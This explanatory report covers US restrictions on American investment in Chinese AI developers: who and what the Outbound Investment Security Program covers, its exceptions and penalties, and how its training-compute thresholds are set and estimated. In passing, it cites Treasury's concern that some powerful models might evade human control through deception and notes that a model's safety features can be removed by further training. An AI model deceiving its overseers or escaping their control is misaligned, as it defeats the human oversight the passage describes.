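# US limits on investment in Chinese AI, and the legal basis for restraining AI through finance

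## What does the US outbound investment program do?

The United States government bans some American investments in Chinese companies that develop artificial intelligence and requires investors to report others. The Department of the Treasury has enforced these rules since 2 January 2025 through its Outbound Investment Security Program (the Outbound program), which also covers Chinese semiconductor and quantum technology companies.

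The current regulations are called Part 850, after their place in the federal code. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury proposed replacing them with a stricter set, Part 851, which is not yet in force. According to the proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), Treasury received roughly 100 reports of investments in AI and semiconductors over about 21 months, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors. That count excludes any deal that an investor dropped because of the ban.

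### Who and what the program covers

The program's duties apply to US persons. *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023), the executive order behind the program, defines a US person as any American citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. In an example from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a foreign citizen who works in the United States for a foreign company is a US person, but the employer is not. A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, but its parent must report the subsidiary's reportable deals and take reasonable steps to prevent forbidden ones.

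A country of concern is one whose technology strategy the president has identified as a threat to US national security. Biden listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Treasury's new proposal would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, in line with a statute that Congress passed in December 2025. In *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins considers the additions largely symbolic because existing sanctions already keep most American investors out of those four countries.

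The company receiving the investment is a covered foreign person if it has the specified ties to a country of concern and works on a listed technology. A company can have those ties even if its headquarters are elsewhere. In one Treasury example, a firm with no office or registration in China has the necessary ties because six voting directors on its ten-member board are Chinese citizens.

The program covers two classes of investment in such companies. US persons may not make "prohibited" transactions, and must report "notifiable" ones to Treasury. Biden told Treasury to ban only investments involving technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance a country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and to require reports where a technology "may contribute" to the threat. The program doesn't ban other investments or require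 reports on them.

Investors file the report after the deal, so it is not a request for permission. Treasury acknowledges receipt and may ask questions, but it does not tell investors whether it agrees with their reading of the rules. The reports give the government information. *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024), a guide to the regulations by the law firm Gibson Dunn, suggests that they will help Treasury decide where to move the line later between prohibited deals and deals that only have to be reported.

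For AI, that line depends partly on what a system is for and partly on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Under Part 850, an investor must generally report a stake in a developer whose model took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and may not buy one if the model took more than 10^25, a hundred times as many. The proposed Part 851 would remove these thresholds. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), Treasury would ban investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system, the Trump administration's new name for an AI system.

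### A security measure

An agency may use its powers only for the purposes the law allows, and those purposes are its mandate. The Outbound program's purpose is national security. On the day Biden signed the order, a senior administration official twice described it to reporters as "a national security action, not an economic one" (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order*, 2023).

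Governments also limit finance to prevent losses that could damage lenders or the financial system. These stability-based restraints differ from security-based restraints, which limit finance because the activity it would pay for threatens national security. For example, a supervisor might make a bank reduce its heavy lending to companies that build data centers because widespread defaults could make the bank fail. The supervisor could do this regardless of what the data centers compute or for whom.

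The Outbound program applies regardless of whether an investment is financially sound. It can prohibit a stake in a profitable Chinese chip designer, but it does not cover a reckless investment in a Chinese restaurant chain. The program also does not restrain AI development as such. It does not cover an American's investment in an American developer, however much compute the developer uses, because the threat Biden identified was the military and intelligence use of these technologies by a country of concern.

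### How it differs from other controls

The best-known American investment control applies to incoming rather than outbound investment and is run by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), CFIUS reviews a small subset of incoming deals, mainly mergers and acquisitions, that could give foreigners control of a US business and raise security concerns. It can clear a deal, attach conditions or restrict it.

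Investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rules, as Treasury does not review outbound deals case by case. Some members of Congress wanted case-by-case review, and one bill would have created a process nicknamed "reverse CFIUS", but neither Biden nor Congress adopted that model. Treasury expects investors to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" first, and those who don't may be responsible for what they would have learned. For a stake in an AI startup, this can mean asking the founders how much compute they used and writing their answer into the contract.

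Treasury can force an investor to undo a prohibited deal and can impose civil penalties. As of December 2025, the maximum penalty was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Latham & Watkins. Small deals can also lead to fines. In July 2026 Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting that one of its subsidiaries had put $92,500, less than half the amount of the fine, into a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

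The hands-off approach has two partial exceptions. Treasury may exempt a particular transaction in the national interest, and the 2025 statute requires it to set up a confidential process for investors to ask whether a planned deal would be prohibited, though the answers will not bind anyone. Many investors had asked for a process like this.

The program more closely resembles export controls, which the Department of Commerce uses to keep sensitive goods, software and technology away from foreign buyers, including the advanced chips on which developers train AI models. Officials on the 2023 press call argued that export controls left a gap because they do not cover investments that help a foreign country develop its own such technology. For example, Commerce can stop an American company from selling an advanced chip to a Chinese AI developer, but it cannot use export controls to stop an American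 fund from buying a stake in a Chinese company that is designing its own chip.

Congress could have closed the gap in 2018, when it strengthened CFIUS. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers and officials weakened or removed the proposed outbound provisions, partly in response to pressure from business, and Congress reformed export controls instead.

Sanctions usually apply to companies that the government has put on a list, so Americans know whom to avoid. Part 850 instead defines activities, and any Chinese company that takes up one of them can become a covered foreign person without notice from anyone. Treasury has said that it does not intend to publish a list of such companies, although the 2025 statute allows it to create a public database. However, a deal that would otherwise only need a report becomes prohibited if the target already appears on certain government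 lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations that face export restrictions. The 2025 statute also separately allows the president to sanction Chinese companies with significant operations in defense or surveillance technology.

One deal can fall under several of these regimes, and permission under one does not carry over to the others. For example, an investor with a Treasury sanctions license must still comply with the Outbound program.

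### Why restrict investment at all?

In the executive order, Biden argued that some American investments speed up progress in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing in countries of concern, and that this progress would help them build better weapons and break codes. He also said these countries direct long-term efforts at technologies that their armed forces and intelligence services need, and remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, so a commercial company's work can end up in a weapons program.

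Biden's order based the case for restricting American investments on more than the money they provide. It states that they often come with "intangible benefits": standing and prominence, help with management, networks of investors and skilled people, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which created Part 850, repeats the list and describes US investments as often "more valuable than their capital alone".

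A startup that takes money from a well-known American venture capital fund may also get a partner who has built companies before and can introduce it to engineers and customers. The fund's reputation also makes it easier to persuade the next investor. This help is as useful to a company that makes surveillance software as to one that makes games. Biden gave no estimate in the order of how much it speeds up a company's work, so the claim that it does rests on a plausible account of what investors do.

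This reasoning explains much of the program's coverage. Treasury concentrated on private equity and venture capital stakes, joint ventures and new operations built from scratch, since these tend to bring the investor into contact with the business. It generally left out publicly traded shares, because someone who buys a few shares in a Chinese AI company on a stock exchange does not advise its management or find it engineers. The Congressional Research Service raises the question of whether such passive investment might still help China develop technology with both civilian and military uses, which depends on how much the money matters by itself.

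The outbound program covers transfers of expertise only when they accompany an investment. Under Treasury's guidance, technology licenses, consulting contracts and procurement contracts are not covered transactions unless the parties use them to evade the rules. An American may also take a job at a Chinese company in which other Americans may not invest. Export controls may cover some of the technology transferred in these ways.

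The first doubt about the rationale is that China has ample capital of its own. Before the program existed, Zachary Arnold, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional advisory commission that American capital was "not currently a limiting factor" for China's technology industry (*Zachary Arnold's Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). He said foreign investors were active there but not central. Chinese authorities were investing heavily in favored technologies, partly through "guidance funds" that combine public and private capital, although these funds had often performed poorly and Arnold thought their long-term contribution was uncertain.

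Arnold's testimony only partly weakens Biden's argument, because he also thought that Chinese technology companies depended more on other foreign inputs, such as expertise, which is close to what Biden meant by intangible benefits. If Arnold was right, the case for the program has to rest mainly on the help that comes with American money, and the gaps for consulting and employment are harder to justify. He preferred to strengthen American advantages in skilled people, with investment restrictions in a supporting role and only in coordination with allies.

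When Biden signed the order, The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* similarly reported that Chinese startups could miss American know-how as much as American venture capital, but that investors from other countries were ready to step in. Beijing has since shown some willingness to do without American money. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* described a plan to require Chinese government approval for US investment in leading Chinese AI companies. The plan suggests that Beijing does not think its developers badly need foreign capital, though it may simply value control over their technology more.

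### Timeline

The program began under Biden, and the Trump administration now proposes to expand it. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Treasury proposed the change on AI because it thinks the technology now moves too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the new rules would not apply retroactively and that Part 850 remains in force while Treasury completes them.

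- 9 August 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14105, declares a national emergency and directs Treasury to write the rules.
- 15 November 2024: Treasury publishes the final rule, Part 850.
- 2 January 2025: Part 850 takes effect. It generally applies to deals that close on or after this date, even if the parties signed earlier.
- 18 December 2025: President Trump signs the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which gives the program its own statute for seven years.
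- 22 October 2026: Treasury proposes Part 851.
- 7 December 2026: the period for public comments on the proposal closes.
- 13 March 2027: the COINS Act's deadline for a final rule.

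## How does the current rule treat an AI investment?

Part 850 requires investors to apply a series of tests to their own deals. They must establish who is investing, what kind of transaction it is, whether the company has the necessary ties to China, what AI it develops, and what they knew or should have known. An investor must report or drop a deal only if it meets every test.

Suppose a venture capital fund in California wants to buy 5 percent of a startup in Hangzhou whose AI software detects intruders in company networks. The fund may invest but must report the purchase, because cybersecurity is on Treasury's list of notifiable uses. If the startup also planned a version for Chinese intelligence agencies to use for spying, the fund could not invest. If the software instead sorted holiday photos and had been trained with little computing power, the fund would generally have no duties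 under the program.

### The investor

The California fund is a US person because it is organized under American law. It might instead invest through a fund it manages in Hong Kong. That fund is not a US person, but Part 850 (U.S. Treasury, 2024) classes it as a "controlled foreign entity" and places duties on its American parent.

A US person is the parent of a foreign entity if it holds more than 50 percent of either the shareholder votes or the board votes. It is also the parent if it is the entity's general partner, managing member or, for a pooled fund, investment adviser. An American firm can therefore be the parent of a foreign fund that invests only other people's money.

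Investors that hold stakes through several layers of companies have to add them up. If an American company owns 60 percent of a Singapore company, it counts all the votes the Singapore company holds as its own. Suppose the Singapore company has 30 percent of the votes in a Chinese fund and the American company holds another 25 percent directly. The total is 55 percent, so the American company is the fund's parent. If the American company owned only half of the Singapore company, it would count only half of the 30 percent. Its total would be 40 percent, and it would not be the parent.

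To judge whether a parent took reasonable steps to prevent a prohibited deal by an entity it controls, Treasury considers whether the parent has a compliance agreement with the entity, uses its shareholder rights, trains staff, and keeps and audits internal controls. One commenter on the draft rule doubted that an owner with 51 percent of the votes could stop a subsidiary's deal. Treasury replied that it was reasonable to expect a majority owner to have influence over its subsidiary's compliance.

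### The deal

Part 850 covers six kinds of transaction, with no minimum size:

- Buying shares in a covered foreign person, or an interest that can turn into shares, such as a convertible note.
- Converting such an interest into shares, if the investor acquired it on or after 2 January 2025.
- Lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of the profits or a right to appoint directors.
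- Buying, leasing or developing land, operations or other assets in China, if this will create a covered foreign person or bring a Chinese company into a listed activity.
- Entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, if the venture will engage in a listed activity.
- Becoming a limited partner (an investor who supplies money but does not run the fund) in a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors. This counts only if the fund goes on to make a deal that would be covered if a US person made it.

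Ordinary loans are not on the list. An American bank may lend to a Chinese AI developer at interest and take shares in the developer as collateral. If the developer defaults and the bank takes possession of the shares, the bank has generally acquired equity and has to apply the tests. The rule makes exceptions for shares pledged before 2 January 2025 and for lenders that did not know the shares were in a covered foreign person.

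Buying a convertible note and converting it can be two separate covered transactions. The California fund could lawfully buy a note from the Hangzhou startup and report it. If the startup then took up intelligence work, the rule could bar the fund from converting the note into shares.

How the rule treats a limited partner depends on where the fund is organized. An American fund is itself a US person and must follow the rules, so Treasury does not treat its limited partners as having bought into the Chinese company. A foreign fund may have no such duty, so Treasury applies the rules to its American limited partners instead. The partner's transaction is complete only when the fund acquires its interest in the covered foreign person, which may be years after the partner committed its money.

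### The target

The Hangzhou startup is a "person of a country of concern" because its headquarters are in China. A company also qualifies if it is incorporated in China or has its principal place of business there. The term also covers the Chinese government, entities it controls, and Chinese citizens and permanent residents who are not also US citizens or permanent residents.

A company based outside China qualifies if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shareholder votes, board votes or equity. For example, a Singapore startup would qualify if two unrelated Chinese investors held 30 and 20 percent of it. The rule also extends one level down, to any company in which the startup holds at least half.

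This threshold is slightly lower than the one for American control, which requires more than half. If an American company and a Chinese company each own half of a Singapore AI developer and split its board evenly, the developer counts as Chinese under the program. Those facts alone do not make it a controlled foreign entity of the American company.

A Chinese company becomes a covered foreign person when it engages in a listed activity, however small a part of its business that is. Several commenters asked for a minimum level of activity, so that a side project unrelated to the investment would not count. The U.S. Department of the Treasury refused, arguing that American investors can greatly speed up the growth of young companies and saying it saw no way to confine an investor's help to the harmless parts of a business. A company also can't escape the rule by pausing the activity while it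 raises money.

A holding company in the Cayman Islands can be a covered foreign person because of its stake in an AI developer in Beijing, even if it has no Chinese owners and develops nothing itself. This applies if it has shares in the developer, a seat on its board or contractual control over it, and if more than half of the holding company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to the developer or to several such companies together. The holding company can leave out any company that accounts for less than $50,000 of the figure in question.

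One commenter wanted Treasury to look only at revenue and income, which are easier to find. Treasury kept the two spending measures because a young company with expensive technology may earn almost nothing. In principle, even an American company could be a covered foreign person under this test.

### Developing an AI system

Treasury defines an AI system so broadly that a spam filter seems to qualify. The definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The system must use data to perceive its environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to reach a result. Any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system is also an AI system.

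The company must also "develop" the system, which covers work before serial production, including design, substantive modification and prototype testing. Many companies build products on other firms' models, and commenters worried that merely adding someone else's AI to a product would make a company a covered foreign person. Treasury answered in a note to the rule that the company must do something like designing or substantively modifying the model. For example, a company that removes another firm's safeguards from a model is developing an AI system.

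A further note protects companies that customize, configure or fine-tune (train further on their own data) another firm's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use. A furniture maker in Guangdong, for example, can fine-tune a model to answer its employees' questions without becoming a covered foreign person on that basis. The note does not apply if the company sells or licenses the result, or if the internal use is military, government intelligence or mass surveillance. It also excludes models for digital forensics tools, penetration testing tools or the control of robots, including the furniture maker's own robot arms.

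That list of exclusions does not include general cybersecurity, although that use can make an investment notifiable. A Chinese bank that fine-tunes a model to secure its own network therefore appears to keep the protection, while a startup that sells such a model does not.

### The AI triggers

Because the definition is so broad, a set of triggers determines which AI developers the rule covers. The triggers are based on the system's use, the computing power used to train it, and whether the developer is on certain government lists.

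| Trigger | Condition in Part 850 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | System "designed to be exclusively used for" it, or which the developer "intends to be used for" it | Prohibited |
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | System "designed to be used for" it, but outside the row above | Notifiable |
| Cybersecurity applications, digital forensics tools, penetration testing tools or control of robotic systems | System "intended by the covered foreign person or joint venture to be used for" any of these | Notifiable |
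| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Training compute | More than 10^23 operations, but outside the row above | Notifiable |
| Government lists | Developer meets any trigger above and is on a specified list, such as the Entity List | Prohibited |

Military use includes choosing targets, simulating combat, designing weapons, and the logistics and maintenance of combat systems. Treasury's examples of intelligence and mass surveillance uses include image recognition, location tracking and searching text, audio or video. Digital forensics tools recover evidence from devices, and penetration testing tools attack a computer system to find its weaknesses.

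Whether an investment is banned or only has to be reported can depend on the word "exclusively". For example, an investment in software that recognizes vehicles in aerial photographs is prohibited if the developer designed the software only to pick targets for drones. It is also prohibited if the developer designed the software for traffic planners too, but intends to sell it to the army for targeting. The investment must be reported but is not prohibited if the design allows for targeting among other uses and the developer does not intend the software for any military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purpose.

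That last case is odd because people rarely design a product for a use they do not intend. It probably covers systems with obvious military features whose developers have only civilian customers in mind. An investor has to find out what the founders plan as well as what the software can do, and founders can change or misdescribe their plans. Treasury treats each new version of a system as a separate system when judging end uses, so the answer for one version may not hold for the next.

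Treasury did not want to cover AI that has only consumer or other civilian uses and no potential consequences for national security. The use triggers mostly serve that aim, but they do not exempt whole industries. Treasury kept the definition broad when one commenter asked it to exclude medical AI. A medical system therefore falls outside the program only if it meets none of the triggers. For example, a surgical robot's control software would make an investment notifiable.

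### What the investor knew

Most transactions are covered only if the investor knows at the time that the company is a covered foreign person. Treasury counts actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability, and "reason to know" as knowledge. The duty to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry matters because an investor who never asked what the Hangzhou startup's software was for may still have had reason to know.

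Treasury considers what the investor asked, what contractual promises it obtained or sought, and whether it checked the company's answers against public information and commercial databases. It also looks for signs that the investor deliberately avoided information or ignored warnings such as evasive replies.

Commenters pointed out that much of the information about a Chinese startup is in Chinese, that the rest may be available only from the company, and that venture capital deals move quickly. They asked for a safe harbor, a fixed list of steps that would protect any investor who completed them. Treasury declined, saying it would weigh all the circumstances of each deal. It also rejected a proposal to consider only the information an investor already had, because this could reward "purposeful blindness". But it does not require an investor to read everything that is publicly available.

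An investment is not a covered transaction if the investor makes a proper inquiry and still has no reason to know the facts that would make it one. Treasury gives the example of a company whose employees work on a listed technology without management's knowledge, so its investor may have had no reason to know either.

An investor who gains actual knowledge of the missing fact after the deal closes must report it within 30 days, even if the deal would have been prohibited. The report has to explain why the investor did not know earlier and what checks it made. Treasury can still conclude that the investor knew at the time of the deal.

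### The exceptions

Treasury exempts several kinds of transaction that would otherwise meet the tests. It wanted to spare routine financial activity that was unlikely to give Chinese companies the expertise, contacts and reputation that can come with American money.

That reasoning explains the exception for publicly traded securities, which applies on any exchange in the world and in any currency. The exception also covers American mutual funds and index funds, so savers do not have to check whether their retirement funds hold shares in a Chinese AI company.

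A limited partner's stake in a private fund is exempt if the partner has committed no more than $2 million, including any money it invests alongside the fund through related vehicles. A partner that small is unlikely to have much influence on the companies the fund backs. A larger partner's stake is exempt if the fund makes a binding promise not to use the partner's capital for covered transactions. The $2 million exemption applies only to stakes in funds, so buying shares directly in a private Chinese AI company is not exempt just because the investment is small.

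The exceptions for public securities and fund stakes do not apply if the investor gains rights beyond the usual protections of a minority shareholder. Treasury's examples of those protections include the power to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution, but not a seat on the board.

American companies with existing Chinese subsidiaries can continue to finance them under an exception for transactions within a corporate group. The money may support activities that are not on Treasury's list, or listed activities that the subsidiary already carried on before 2 January 2025. The exception does not apply if the subsidiary uses the money to start a new listed activity.

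Other exceptions let investors honor binding commitments made before 2 January 2025 and let employees receive shares as part of their pay. An American investor may also buy out all the Chinese owners of a company if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. Such a buyout reduces Chinese ownership of the technology, so banning it would work against the program's purpose.

A deal that fits none of these may still qualify for the national interest exemption. The investor has to apply and explain how the deal would affect the national interest. Treasury may consider whether the deal helps American supply chains, defense production or technological leadership, and what harm a ban would do to national security. Treasury can attach conditions to an exemption, and its decision is valid only if it is in writing and signed by the assistant secretary for investment security or a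 deputy.

### Directing a foreign fund's deal

Many Americans work for foreign investment firms that are not US persons. Part 850 does not prevent these firms from investing in a Chinese AI developer, but it bans a US person from "knowingly directing" a deal that would be prohibited for an American investor.

The ban applies to people with authority to make decisions for the firm or take a substantial part in them, such as officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities. They break it by using that authority to direct, order, decide on or approve the deal. An American partner at a fund in Singapore could not vote for an investment in a Chinese company that designs targeting software. A junior analyst there without such authority could still research the company.

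The partner can avoid a violation by taking no part in the formal decision, which includes making no recommendation, and by not negotiating with the Chinese company or working on the transaction documents. The fund's other partners may then go ahead. The ban does not cover notifiable deals, so the American partner could approve an investment in a cybersecurity startup. If the fund is a controlled foreign entity, however, its American parent would have to report that investment.

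### Reports, fines and forced sales

An investor has 30 calendar days after a notifiable deal closes to file a report through Treasury's website. The report must give the commercial reason for the deal, its value, the investor's resulting stake and board seats, the Chinese company's owners and managers, and the listed activity that makes the deal notifiable. It must also describe the known uses and users of the company's technology. A senior officer certifies that the report is accurate and complete. The investor must keep the report and its supporting documents, including pitch decks and side agreements, for ten years.

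Treasury generally keeps the reports confidential, but it may share them with Congress, other government bodies and allied governments. An investor that cannot obtain some of the required information must explain why and describe its efforts to get it.

For small deals, the maximum civil fine is a fixed amount that rises with inflation and went from $368,136 to $377,700 for 2025, according to *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). Willful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury refers such cases to the Department of Justice.

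Treasury's power to undo a deal covers only prohibited transactions. If an investor fails to report a notifiable deal, Treasury can fine it but cannot use this power to make it sell its stake.

A violation doesn't automatically lead to a fine. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists factors the department may weigh, including the harm to national security, whether the investor acted carelessly or on purpose, how senior the people involved were, and whether anyone tried to hide the violation. Cooperation and a good compliance record can count in the investor's favor.

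An investor can also get credit for coming forward, if it does so early enough. Treasury generally gives none when someone else has already reported the conduct or when the investor was answering a subpoena. Treasury also invites tips from the public, so an investor with something to disclose has a reason to hurry.

### The first penalty

Treasury has announced one penalty under these rules, the $200,000 fine of July 2026. It made the fine public on 7 October 2026, in an announcement that Targeted News Service carried. The investor was Amidi, LLC, the parent of the organization behind Plug and Play Tech Center, and the Chinese company is known as Noematrix. Treasury was already pursuing possible violations by May 2025, according to *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025), a note by the American law firm Cooley.

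According to the U.S. Treasury's *Enforcement* page, the subsidiary that invested was a Chinese fund, which put about $92,478 into Noematrix. Treasury classified the fund as a controlled foreign entity. The fund was allowed to make a notifiable investment, but Amidi had to report it.

The target was Noematrix, whose full name is Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology Company Limited. Treasury describes it as a private Chinese company that develops AI, robotics and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Treasury did not say which AI trigger the company met.

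The exception for publicly traded securities did not apply because Noematrix was a private company. The deal's size did not exempt it either, because the $2 million limit covers only limited partners' stakes in funds, and here the fund invested in Noematrix directly. Treasury's public account does not cover what Amidi knew about Noematrix's work.

The deal took place on 19 April 2025, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a news report based on Treasury's release. If it closed that day, the report to Treasury was due by 19 May. Treasury found the transaction through its own compliance and market monitoring. This suggests investors cannot count on small deals by foreign subsidiaries going unnoticed, though one case is little evidence of how many Treasury misses.

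The Taiwanese reporter 方 (2026) pointed out in *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* that Treasury did not accuse Noematrix of wrongdoing or ban the investment. Amidi could have avoided the penalty by filing a report on time, and the fund could have kept its stake.

Twice the value of the investment is $184,956, so Treasury could impose a $200,000 fine only because the law allows a higher fixed maximum for small deals. The fine was a little over half of the 2025 maximum. Treasury did not explain how it chose the amount.

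## Which AI models do the compute thresholds catch?

A Chinese company that makes AI only for farmers or schoolteachers can still fall under Part 850 if training its model took enough computing power. The reporting threshold of 10^23 operations is low enough to cover fairly small language models. The general ban applies above 10^25 operations, so it covers only the developers of very large models. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the order of the letters in DNA, the ban applies above 10^24 operations.

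Each threshold is a total number of operations, regardless of how fast they are performed. Treasury's 2024 draft of the rule also covered supercomputers that could perform 200 petaflops, or 2 × 10^17 operations a second. Running nonstop at full theoretical speed, a machine of that size would reach 10^23 operations in about six days and 10^25 in about 19 months. A developer with more chips would reach the same totals sooner.

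The draft set separate supercomputer limits for calculations with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. The AI thresholds count operations of any kind, so using shorter, less precise numbers that chips can process faster doesn't reduce a developer's count.

### How Treasury chose the numbers

When the U.S. Department of the Treasury first outlined the program in August 2023, it defined which AI systems would be covered based on their use. Some commenters recommended adding frontier models, the most advanced of their time, and identifying them by technical measurements. In July 2024, Treasury published a draft that offered several possible thresholds for comment.

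| Threshold | Options in the July 2024 draft | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | 10^23 |
| Ban, AI systems in general | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Ban, mainly biological sequence data | 10^23 or 10^24 | 10^24 |

Treasury argued in the draft that powerful models could help people design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or carry out severe cyberattacks. It also expected these models to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and mentioned that some might evade human control through deception. Treasury set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data because it thought that smaller ones could already help someone design a biological weapon.

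These dangers explain why Treasury wanted to cover powerful models, but they aren't evidence that the danger begins at any particular number of operations. Treasury set the numbers largely by looking at existing models. In its explanation of the final rule, it wrote that 10^23 operations would catch models at the lower end of the large-scale models released so far. It had chosen that figure based on how many publicly known Chinese models the threshold would cover. The figure was the lowest of the proposed reporting thresholds, according to a summary of the final rule on LexBlog.

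For the ban, Treasury compared the number and origin of known models at each power of ten from 10^23 to 10^26, and considered estimates of how training compute would grow. It concluded that its chosen thresholds covered a number of models from China whose scale and ability mattered for national security, including some trained mainly on biological data. The thresholds therefore reflected the AI industry of 2024 and could become outdated even if Treasury's view of the dangers stayed the same.

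Several commenters wanted the ban to start at 10^26 operations, arguing that this would better target the most dangerous systems and match Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. One of them noted that developers had already used 10^25 operations to train some widely available commercial models. If a Chinese company can obtain a model of that size, keeping American investors away from another company that is building one may achieve little. Treasury kept the stricter threshold of 10^25.

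One commenter objected to the biological threshold because it thought the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive. It wanted investors only to report these deals, so that the government could learn more about such models. Another preferred separate rules on the use of biological data. Treasury kept the ban but set the threshold at 10^24 operations, the higher of its two options. Investors must still report stakes in developers of biological models trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, because the general reporting threshold applies to them too.

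### Estimating a model's compute

An investor who doesn't know a model's training compute can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The usual formula is:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Tokens are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words.

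The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Many developers divide a model into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The formula counts only the parameters active for each token, so a model with several hundred billion total parameters may need no more training compute per token than a much smaller one.

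Suppose the Hangzhou startup trains a language model that has 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about 33 times the reporting threshold and a third of the threshold for the ban. The California fund could therefore buy a stake but would have to report it, if the startup met none of the other triggers for a ban. The startup would have to train the same model on about 45 trillion tokens to cross 10^25.

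| Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 238 trillion |
| 37 billion | 450 billion | 45 trillion |
| 70 billion | 240 billion | 24 trillion |
| 200 billion | 83 billion | 8.3 trillion |

Even a 7-billion-parameter model passes the reporting threshold if it is trained on a few trillion tokens. Reaching the ban threshold takes a much larger model, far more data, or both. The ban threshold is ten times lower for biological models, so one with 40 billion parameters would reach it with about 4.2 trillion tokens.

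The formula is approximate. It leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate the tokens in a long text to one another, and it leaves out later stages of training unless the investor adds them separately. One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. This stage can require a great deal of computation that is not reflected in the published size of the training data.

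Rough estimates are often good enough because the thresholds are far apart. Even if the true figure for the Hangzhou model were three times the estimate, it would fall just short of 10^25. The investor needs better information when an estimate is close to a threshold.

An investor can also estimate the total from the hardware. If the startup ran 2,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 60 days at 40 percent of full speed, it performed about 4.1 × 10^24 operations. A large gap between this figure and the estimate from the formula may mean that the developer left out a stage of training or overstated how efficiently it used its chips.

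### Why use compute at all?

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because compute can be measured. An investor can ask a developer for the figure and check it against the developer's chips and training data. It is harder to establish whether the developer designed its software "exclusively" for military use, especially when the company is young and its plans are changing. One commenter told Treasury that a compute threshold had limitations but was easier to administer than other criteria. Treasury likewise argued that the reporting threshold would sometimes spare investors from judging what a system was designed for.

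Companies had asked for this kind of test. In its comments on the draft, USCBC (2024), a trade association for American companies that do business in China, urged Treasury to publish "fact-based technical criteria" for deciding which AI systems the ban covered. It also asked Treasury to explain "intended use" and "exclusive use" more clearly.

When developers use similar methods, those who use more compute for training generally get more capable models, so a high total is a reasonable warning sign. A compute threshold also catches general-purpose systems. A sufficiently capable chatbot could help with intelligence analysis or cyberattacks even if its developer didn't design it for the army.

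Treasury relied on this connection when commenters asked it to exempt investments in areas such as healthcare, education and agriculture. It replied that any system with a listed use, or trained with more than 10^23 operations, was inherently sophisticated or purposeful enough to matter for national security. For example, an investor in a company whose model diagnoses crop diseases must report the deal if the model exceeds the threshold.

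### What the thresholds miss

Training compute becomes a poor guide to a model's ability when developers find more efficient training methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer could match a model that took 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train using only 8 × 10^24. An investor barred from backing the developer of the first model would only have to report a stake in the developer of the second.

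Treasury raised this problem in its 2024 draft. It asked whether to adjust the definition for specialized models that need less compute because their developers train them on high-quality data. It also asked about models whose safety features someone can remove with further training. The danger of these models depends partly on how easy that removal is, which the number of operations does not measure.

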